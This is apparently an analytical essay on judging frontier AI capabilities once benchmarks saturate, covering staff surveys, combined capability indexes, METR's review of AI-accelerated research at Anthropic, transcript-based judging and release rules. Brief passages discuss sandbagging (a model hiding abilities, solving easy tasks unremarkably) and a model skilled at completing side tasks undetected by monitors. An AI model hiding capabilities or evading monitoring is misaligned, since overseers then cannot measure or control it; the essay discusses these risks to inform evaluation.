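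An outsider can't tell from three published examples which of these is closer to the truth. A developer chooses which failures to publish, just as it does with successes, and the examples don't come with a count of how often the model got such things right. People, too, misremember how software behaves and pick flattering measurements. Anthropic replies that its models make strange choices that a human researcher would not. Its staff are in a position to know this, but outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

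The assumption is weakest when a model's abilities are uneven. A model that checks its facts badly could still speed up research a great deal if it were extraordinarily good at other things and people checked its facts. Anthropic considered this in April and thought it unlikely. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a narrow ability would have to be extreme to double the pace of that work, and that staff would notice an ability that extreme.

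METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.1's abilities were uneven. The model did markedly better than the public Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, though its training may have included similar tasks. It remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model's strengths alone were not enough to accelerate research drastically, because feedback in real research is often slower and more expensive than in a test.

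Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing the pace of progress rather than the replacement of its researchers. The staff may therefore have been right all year about the question they were answering. The same faults appeared in April and September while progress sped up, so they were a poor guide to whether the company was approaching the threshold. By then METR had changed its own question, and in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set aside full automation and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research.

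Models sometimes fail because of their tools or the time limit. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. The early version missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and partly because it ran out of time. That attempt doesn't show whether it would have succeeded with more time. Anthropic tried to allow for better tools by asking survey respondents about the next three months, but respondents then had to guess what those tools would do. METR was especially sceptical that people can judge the upper limit of a model they have hardly used.

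A model that hid an ability would leave the same evidence as one that lacked it. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected, so that result is a little less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

Staff can misjudge a model in either direction. In April, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. METR suspects that the figure was too high. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times the reported gain. If people overrate the help they get from a model, their opinion that it can't replace them may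 deserve more weight, but someone can overrate a tool and still underrate its chances of doing their job.

### The case for trusting informed users

Anthropic's researchers are nevertheless unusually good judges of whether a model could replace them. They use it in their own jobs every day, and they would save themselves a lot of work by handing over anything it could do. Their experience covers vague projects lasting a week or more, which nobody has managed to turn into good tests, and unlike a test, it has no maximum score. Hiding an ability would also be much harder for a model over months of ordinary work than during a single test that it might recognise.

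METR has reached similar conclusions, also by inferring from a model's mistakes that it lacks a capability. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). It still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results looked roughly in line with the existing trend. METR also had a good deal of outside evidence about earlier models.

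The fact that METR agrees with Anthropic is some evidence for their conclusion, because METR doesn't sell the models. But METR's judgment is not fully independent. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied on benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic and on an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

The best reason to doubt such a judgment is that the company making it has an interest in the result. Anthropic takes on extra obligations if its model crosses the threshold, and the officer who decides works for Anthropic. The judgment may still be right, but others need to be able to check the reasoning, which is particularly hard without a decisive test.

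### How to get better evidence from the same people

Some improvements would take almost no effort. METR recommends that surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let people write any percentage. It also recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording, and reporting how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. It suggests tracking early signs of acceleration as well, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

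Anthropic could also follow up with every respondent or with none, and let outside reviewers read the original answers and conversations. It could score the forecasts too, since both surveys asked about the next three months. By May and July, the company could have compared the answers with what had happened, then given more weight in the next survey to the people who had forecast well.

The officer's judgment would be easier to check if Anthropic wrote down beforehand what would change it, as it does for its expert panels. For example, Anthropic could commit to no longer relying on the model's failure to verify its claims once the model catches as many errors in its own reports as a new employee does. Some staff should also be assigned to make the model succeed, with time and a budget for better tools, because people who report problems in the course of their work usually stop investigating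 a problem once they've found a way around it.

A random sample would be more informative than selected examples. If Anthropic picked 30 week-long projects at random from its researchers' work, and the model could complete none of them without a person stepping in, the company could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below about 10 percent. This would restore an upper limit on the model's ability to replace researchers, which Anthropic lost when its tests became too easy. But a model that failed all 30 projects might still greatly speed up the people working on them, and Anthropic would have to measure the pace of progress directly to find out.

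## Estimating capability from combined scores and from transcripts

Anthropic tracks the pace of AI progress with a combined index, a single capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Such an index can rank models even when they have saturated most of its benchmarks. A newer and less proven method is to examine the saturated tests' transcripts, the full records of how each model solved its tasks. Both methods get more information from results developers already have, so they could be useful during a measurement gap.

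### How a combined index works

The best-known combined index is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve that test designers fit to single tasks, but with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, plus a slope for how quickly scores on it rise with ability. A computer starts with guesses for these numbers, works out the scores they imply, and adjusts the guesses until the implied scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Epoch AI has to choose two of its values, just as the Celsius scale sets freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100.

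Not every model has to take every test. In this invented example, all the slopes are 1.

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Medium test (difficulty 2) | Hard test (difficulty 5) | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | Not taken | 2 |
| B | Not taken | 88% | 27% | 4 |
| C | Not taken | Not taken | 50% | 5 |

Models A and C have no test in common, but the index can still place C three units above A because model B shares a test with each of them.

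A stronger model, D, has an ability of 7, and a new fourth test has a difficulty of 8. Each test has 100 questions. D scores 99.9 percent on the easy test, 99.3 on the medium one, 88 on the hard one and 27 on the new one. Because D solves almost everything on the two easiest tests, they provide only about 2 percent of the information about its ability. The new test provides 64 percent. The standard error of the estimate is 0.18 units with all four tests, 0.30 without the new one, and 1.15 with only the easiest two.

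An index can therefore rank models that have saturated most of its tests, but the ranking depends on the few tests they haven't saturated. If a developer happens to train its models on work resembling the hardest test, the models' index scores will rise even if they have improved at nothing else. Once models saturate that test too, someone has to write a harder one before the index can rank them.

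The shape of the curve also matters, especially near the top. Under the S-shaped curve above, going from 90 to 95 percent on a benchmark takes 3.7 times as much added ability as going from 50 to 55. If task difficulties followed a bell curve instead, it would take only 2.9 times as much. The strongest models often score near the top, so the choice of curve affects how fast they seem to be improving.

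### Anthropic's index and the bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which can include models it hasn't released, unlike an outside group's version. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time, fits one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the chosen date.

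Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) improved on its predecessors by more than the previous trend predicted, but attributed the gains to factors other than AI's help with research. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold of "compressing two years of progress into one", but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic was right to be cautious, because one high score can be either the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and nobody can tell which until more models are released. Later estimates pointed to a faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September, and that the card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models put it at about 1.7.

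An index always detects acceleration late. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend in AECI as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the speedup. If the pace doubled from 15, scores would be only 1.7 points above the old trend after six weeks. dprkay found gaps of about that size between some pairs of models that share a date on the chart and are probably versions of the same model. Distinguishing a doubling from noise would take several months and probably several models.

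Using public release dates can add to the delay. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April, so a chart that used only public release dates would have shown the bend six weeks late. It would also leave out any model that Anthropic never released.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast,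 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not request or receive access to those models.

METR dated each model from when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. In its main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio. As Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the tasks in each benchmark are. With different assumptions about difficulty, METR got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

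When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
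| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including non-public evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgment concerns well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Most of the team agreed with it. The judgment drew on evidence besides the index, so the wide range of index results doesn't refute it. However, that range is most of what outsiders can examine.

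With public models alone, one could reasonably argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the newer internal models make this much harder to argue. But dprkay, who used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different sets of models, found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic sped up, but its lasting pace was well short of double the old one.

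### What caused the speedup

An upward bend in an index of model capability could come from a larger model, a better training method, more computing power, more staff, or AI doing part of the research. METR had to look at what went into the models to tell these causes apart.

It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80 percent. This estimate was subjective and had substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

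The 80 percent matters for Anthropic's AI research automation threshold because the company has to compare its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace is then about 1.6 times the pace without AI, which is short of double. If the true pace is 3 times the old one, the same calculation gives 2.1 times.

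The threshold also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. METR's baseline may have been lower, since a relatively slow period before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold is compatible with METR's findings, but the observed pace is somewhat below the threshold on METR's central figures. The policy also counts expected progress, which Anthropic relied on in November.

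There is a check on whether AI could have had such a large effect. In informal polls on Slack, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra worked out how large the gain would have to be for AI to double the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. In Anthropic's example, where both normally triple in a year, double the pace means 81-fold growth. When compute still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their normal pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
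2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the required gain might be about tenfold.

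Tenfold is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but this only mildly supports METR's conclusion because both numbers are very rough. Anthropic's own April estimate of the requirement was also much higher than Cotra's, at roughly 40-fold.

After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for the speedup in Anthropic's ECI scores, in an entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, ECI scores for the best models began rising about twice as fast, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025, a change visible in the public index. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist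 therefore suggests that Anthropic's speedup may come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It might also help explain the ratio of 1.4, since OpenAI's earlier speedup would make the line before October 2025 steeper. However, METR thinks that AI is now the main cause, though Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

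If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's future scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope. If their rise kept accelerating instead, that would be evidence for AI assistance. A straight line would be less conclusive, because if ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace constant.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more direct evidence. It lists three things to report, and the first is how much AI research AI itself performs. But AI can do a large share of the work without doubling the pace. In August, Claude was already writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and the company still estimated that the speedup was less than twofold.

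### The evidence behind the redactions

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to withhold key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to judge the 80 percent figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

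Outsiders therefore have to decide how far they trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

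METR admitted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That division is one of the three things Anthropic proposes to report publicly.

The conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR still reported that Anthropic was speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR evidently did not just repeat what its host wanted to hear, which is a reason to take its judgment seriously, although it can't show whether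 80 percent is closer to the truth than 50.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, AI significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but the company didn't believe AI had doubled its pace. Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

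METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, the public report's wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

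The public wording, "less than two", accurately summarized the central estimate of 1.97. But the uncertainty in any of these estimates is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, and a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, a developer should publish the number and its range, because which side of the threshold it falls on is mostly chance.

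METR found that Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have been over the threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. A model over the threshold can, however, make outside review of a risk report compulsory. METR reviewed the report anyway, but finished in November, nearly four months after 15 July.

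### What an index can support in a release decision

A combined index measures almost the right thing for the AI research automation threshold, because Anthropic defines that threshold partly by the rate of progress in overall capabilities. A ratio well above 2 that held up under every reasonable set of assumptions would be strong evidence that the rate had doubled. A ratio of 1.9 with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 can't establish whether the rate has doubled, but it is still a good reason for a developer to prepare the safeguards, since they take time to build and the index lags behind the models.

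An index is also useful for deciding when an old risk assessment no longer applies. If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, its policy requires it to discuss how the new model changes the analysis. An index is well suited to this comparison because it doesn't depend on any single test.

A combined score can also help with weaker models. Suppose a company wants to release a small, cheap model that scores well below an older model with a long record of safe public use. The low score is decent evidence that the small model is no more dangerous, unless the company has specially trained it in an area like biology or hacking. This argument can't work for the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

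A general index is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons or hack computers, because two models with the same score can have very different strengths, and only some of those strengths are useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks is more relevant, but it compares models with a trend. Basing a release decision on a score would require knowing the score at which the capability becomes dangerous, which can't be determined from the benchmarks alone.

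### Learning from tasks that models already solve

Once several models solve every task in a benchmark, their scores are the same, but one may go straight to the solution while another makes three false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tests whether such differences can reveal how capable the models are.

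Checking the method required known answers, so the study simulated saturation with benchmarks that still had some hard tasks left. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, coding and hacking. The study grouped models by the half-year of their release and used those from one half-year as references to estimate the ability of those from the next. The main experiment covered 16 newer models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with seven or eight reference models each time.

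The researchers first split each benchmark's tasks into saturated tasks, which the three best reference models had all solved, and harder ones. They set the harder tasks aside to measure every model's true ability, using the same kind of curve that a combined index uses. From the saturated tasks, they kept only the transcripts in which a model had solved the task, so that right and wrong answers could give no clue to its ability.

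Finally, they tried four ways of estimating ability from those transcripts. The most successful was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares the ability shown in two transcripts. Because the reference models have known abilities, their results can be used to convert these comparisons into a position on the ability scale. The other methods scored each transcript on its own, measured simple features such as length and style, and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

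Pairwise judging cut the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26. None of the other three methods was significantly better than the baseline overall. The judge apparently responded to more than length or writing style. It may also be easier to tell which of two solutions is better than to grade one alone.

The 5.3-fold reduction is in squared error, so the typical error fell by a factor of only 2.3, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. Estimates this accurate are useful. With an error of 0.5 units on a curve with a slope of 1, a model expected to solve half of a set of hard tasks might really solve 38 or 62 percent of them.

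The baseline was also very weak because it assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models. The saturated scores alone can't support a better estimate, but a real tester would at least guess that new models are better than old ones. The method would probably beat a simple extrapolation of the trend by less than it beat this baseline.

The method worked best in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in hacking, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The errors also fell in science and mathematics, but not by a statistically significant amount.

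### Hiding parts of the transcript

The researchers then removed the first, middle or last third of the transcripts to see what the judge was relying on. This made little difference in coding and mathematics. In hacking, removing the last third worsened the judge's performance most, but it still did much better than the baseline. Evidence of ability is apparently spread through the whole transcript, so a tester can use part of a transcript when the whole is too long for the judge.

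The kind of content mattered more. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. The baseline figures come from the main experiment, and the others come from a separate comparison in which the errors for complete transcripts were slightly different.

| Domain | Baseline, scores alone | Complete transcripts | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
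| Science | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made its error three to four times as large in every domain except mathematics, where the increase could have been due to chance. Without the reasoning, the judge seems to have done no better than the baseline in science. Hiding tool use, such as the commands a model ran and their output, raised the error in hacking from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in coding, although tool use makes up about half of the transcripts in both domains. Hiding the models' ordinary messages had no significant effect in any domain.

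This gives developers an advantage over outsiders, because a company can read its own models' full reasoning but usually doesn't show it to customers or outside testers. In a test of six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six. Outsiders can therefore get some use from the method in coding, but for hacking or science they would do much better with an agreement that let them read the reasoning.

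### The failure on the first reasoning models

In further tests on earlier periods, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten science and mathematics cases. It did worst in mathematics in early 2025, when the first large group of reasoning models arrived and none of the reference models were reasoning models.

The average squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that did not use extended reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judge placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a curve with a slope of 1, that means expecting a model to solve half of a set of tasks when it can solve between 89 and 95 percent. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably only part of the problem.

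A developer relying on the method in early 2025 would have badly underestimated the new models just as their abilities jumped, and underestimating is the worse error for a release decision. Pairwise judging failed when new models solved problems in a new way. A large jump alone may not be the problem, because the judging was no less accurate for models far above the best reference model. A developer usually knows when it has changed its training method and could disregard the estimate then, but a new way of solving problems might also emerge unplanned.

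Even when the method works, its estimates have a sizeable error. To get an upper bound, a developer would have to add about one unit, which is twice the typical error. The developer would also need to know how much ability the dangerous task requires. A developer who has hard tasks that resemble the dangerous one and that models still fail can run those tasks instead of estimating from transcripts. Without such tasks, the developer can't check whether the transcripts predict the relevant ability.

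The method is therefore better for detecting a gain in capability than for ruling one out. Suppose two models both pass every task in a hacking benchmark, and the judge consistently finds that the new one's solutions show much more ability. The developer has learned something the scores could not show, by running a judge on transcripts it already had. It could restrict access to the new model or have experts test it first. If the judge finds no difference, the developer shouldn't conclude that there is none. The new model may be working in a way the judge doesn't recognise, or it may be deliberately solving the easy tasks in an unremarkable way.

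The estimates would also get less reliable the longer a measurement gap lasted. In the study, researchers had measured the reference models' abilities on tasks those models sometimes failed. In a real gap, the last models with such measurements would be those released just before the tests became too easy. A generation later, the developer would have to use reference models whose abilities it had estimated from transcripts, and any errors in those estimates would carry over into the next ones.

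## Rules for releasing a model whose capability is uncertain

Expert judgment, combined indexes and transcripts can give a developer a rough idea of how likely a model is to have crossed a capability threshold, but rarely a definite answer. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model. How sure the developer needs to be depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

### How small a chance is enough

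Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and C the loss caused by the stronger safeguards, including the legitimate work they hinder. Let L be the expected loss from releasing the model without those safeguards if it has crossed the threshold. L accounts for the chance that nobody will misuse the model.

Without the safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the developer pays C and, if they work perfectly, loses nothing more. It should therefore add them when

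p > C / L

If L is a hundred times C, a 1 percent chance is enough to justify safeguards. At 49 percent, the expected loss from going without safeguards is 49 times the loss from adding them, and at 0.5 percent it is half. Evidence that p is below 50 percent therefore doesn't show whether to add safeguards, since it fits both cases. The lowest answer in Anthropic's February survey had this problem. METR's suggested alternative, "<1% chance", is about where the decision would change.

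The rule also shows roughly how good a test has to be. The invented developer lowered its estimate from 20 percent to about 3 percent when its model failed a rule-out test. If L is a hundred times C, 3 percent is still too high to go without safeguards. A second test of the same quality would lower the estimate to about 0.4 percent, but only if the two tests tend to go wrong for different reasons, unlike two tests run with the same poor tools.

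Outsiders can use the same calculation to work out what a developer's decision implies about the size of L relative to C. A developer that puts the chance at 20 percent and releases without safeguards is acting as though L were less than five times C.

The rule's obvious weakness is that people disagree enormously about L. In the document it uses for legal compliance, Anthropic counts more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, as catastrophic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses much worse outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". If safeguards cost $10 million and L is $1 billion, the developer should add them once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 percent. If L is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.001 percent, and it's hard to imagine evidence that would put a strong model below that. The developer also bears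 much of C, while most of L would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would release too readily.

Safeguards are also imperfect, and the developer has a third option, withholding the model. Suppose L is a hundred times C, the safeguards prevent 80 percent of the loss, and withholding prevents all of it but costs ten times C in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. The table gives the expected cost of each option in multiples of C.

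| Chance that the model has crossed the threshold | Ordinary release | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 13 | 10 |

With these numbers, releasing with safeguards has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 1.25 and 45 percent. A developer in a measurement gap can therefore be very unsure of p and still know what to do.

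Waiting for better evidence may also be worthwhile. At 20 percent, the best option in the table has an expected loss of 5. A perfect test would show four times in five that the developer could release the model normally, with no loss, and one time in five that it should withhold the model, with a loss of 10. The average loss would be 2, so the test is worth waiting for if the loss from the delay is less than 3. An imperfect test would be worth less. OpenAI waited with Astra, and needed 25 days of further work to move from "cannot rule out" to finding that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. Waiting is much less attractive when the next usable test is nine months away.

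### Treating the threshold as crossed

When a test can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, many developers' simplest response is to assume that it does. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for known biological weapons. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December, OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a High risk.

OpenAI first applied the assumption to hacking on 5 February 2026, with a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning. The company had reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that all of them took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a pass mark for each, called a canary threshold. A model that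 misses any of these marks lacks a skill that a serious attacker needs.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI did not conclude that it had the High capability, because it considered these passes "necessary but not sufficient". The hacking puzzles test isolated skills, the second benchmark covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. But OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out, so it switched on the safeguards, including automated monitoring and a programme that gives vetted users access to the more advanced abilities.

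The new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles. On the web applications, which tested consistency, it scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87. OpenAI ran 34 of these tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The gap was clearer on the simulated networks, where the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

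OpenAI added some unnecessary safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex passed the capability tests by luck, but it released a model without safeguards it should have had if GPT-5.2-Codex missed the pass mark by bad luck. A cautious developer should therefore set its pass marks low enough that a dangerous model would still reach them on an unlucky run.

The main advantage of this practice is that it puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. When a test becomes too easy, models start passing it and the company applies safeguards. Otherwise, a company could keep releasing models normally because nobody had proved that they were dangerous. The practice also allows for weak elicitation, in which tests fail to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), on the company's next general-purpose model, lists this as a limit of OpenAI's own tests.

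A fair objection is that the practice restricts models that don't need it. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on short, well-defined problems but weak at long-range planning and at evading defences. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Irregular called the High label "a conservative deployment posture".

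Later events answer the objection well. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of the 11 scenarios in the same test, although its average success rate was only 11 percent. OpenAI says its safeguards against hacking took months to build. If the company had waited for a model to succeed at long attacks before building them, none would have been ready in March.

A developer can treat some thresholds as crossed and still rule out others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 Thinking had not reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. One of its tests consists of 20 problems that had each held up a team at OpenAI for more than a day, and the best model in the comparison solved about 8 percent of them. When even the best model fails most of a test, a developer can make the ordinary argument that its model lacks the capability.

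A less obvious drawback is that people forget which classifications were precautions. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as the first model that "hits" High. Similarly, Anthropic writes in the body of its September system card that it has "conservatively treated" its models as able to help a novice with known biological weapons, but in the summary it judges that Mythos 5.1 has the capability. The safeguards are the same either way, but anyone who later wants to know when models acquired the ability, for example to check a forecast, will instead find the date on which a company decided to be careful.

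### Judging the overall risk

Since version 3, Anthropic's policy has required the company to weigh all the evidence and judge how much risk remains. The September release of Mythos 5.1 is a good argument for this approach. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because its models had misbehaved during hacking evaluations, and not because of any capability score. A company that looked only at whether its models had crossed capability thresholds would not have counted these incidents, although they bear directly on how much harm to expect.

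The same release is also a good case against it. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run a campaign to influence people. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people in it were simulated. Based on comparable results, OpenAI had assumed that the threshold was crossed in hacking, and Anthropic had assumed the same in biology.

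There may be good reasons to treat the two areas differently. A biological attack could kill far more people than an influence campaign, and Anthropic already has filters for biology. But a company that relies on these claims about L and C should state them, because an inconclusive test result does not determine what the company will do.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can compare a risk described as "low" with C/L. In April, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and in June, for Mythos 5, as "low but still not negligible". The June system card describes the risk from misaligned models as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. By September it was "low" in both. Anthropic's descriptions have moved from "very low" to "low" while the releases have continued, and an outsider can't tell which description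 would have led it to withhold a model.

Anthropic's wording did at least show that the company thought the risk was rising. Nobody can calculate these risks precisely, so Anthropic could object that any number would be made up, but a range would be enough. If a company put the chance of a catastrophe from a model at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, people could argue about whether that was right and whether it was acceptable. They could also notice if the next range was ten times higher.

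### Releasing in stages, or in two forms

A developer can also limit who gets a model, or which parts of it they get, while it learns more about the model. In early 2026, training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing whether a model behaved as intended before letting staff use it widely. Once staff had the model, they discovered how good it was at hacking. In April, Anthropic offered it to a small group of partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity, a restriction that its policy did not require.

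The review of the model lasted only one day. A review that short can catch frequent misbehavior but will usually miss misbehavior that is rare. Anthropic later reported that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much.

In June Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the general public. The model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Fable has filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. When a filter in one of Anthropic's apps detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Mythos has the relevant filters lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 was about as good at hacking as Opus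 4.8, as intended.

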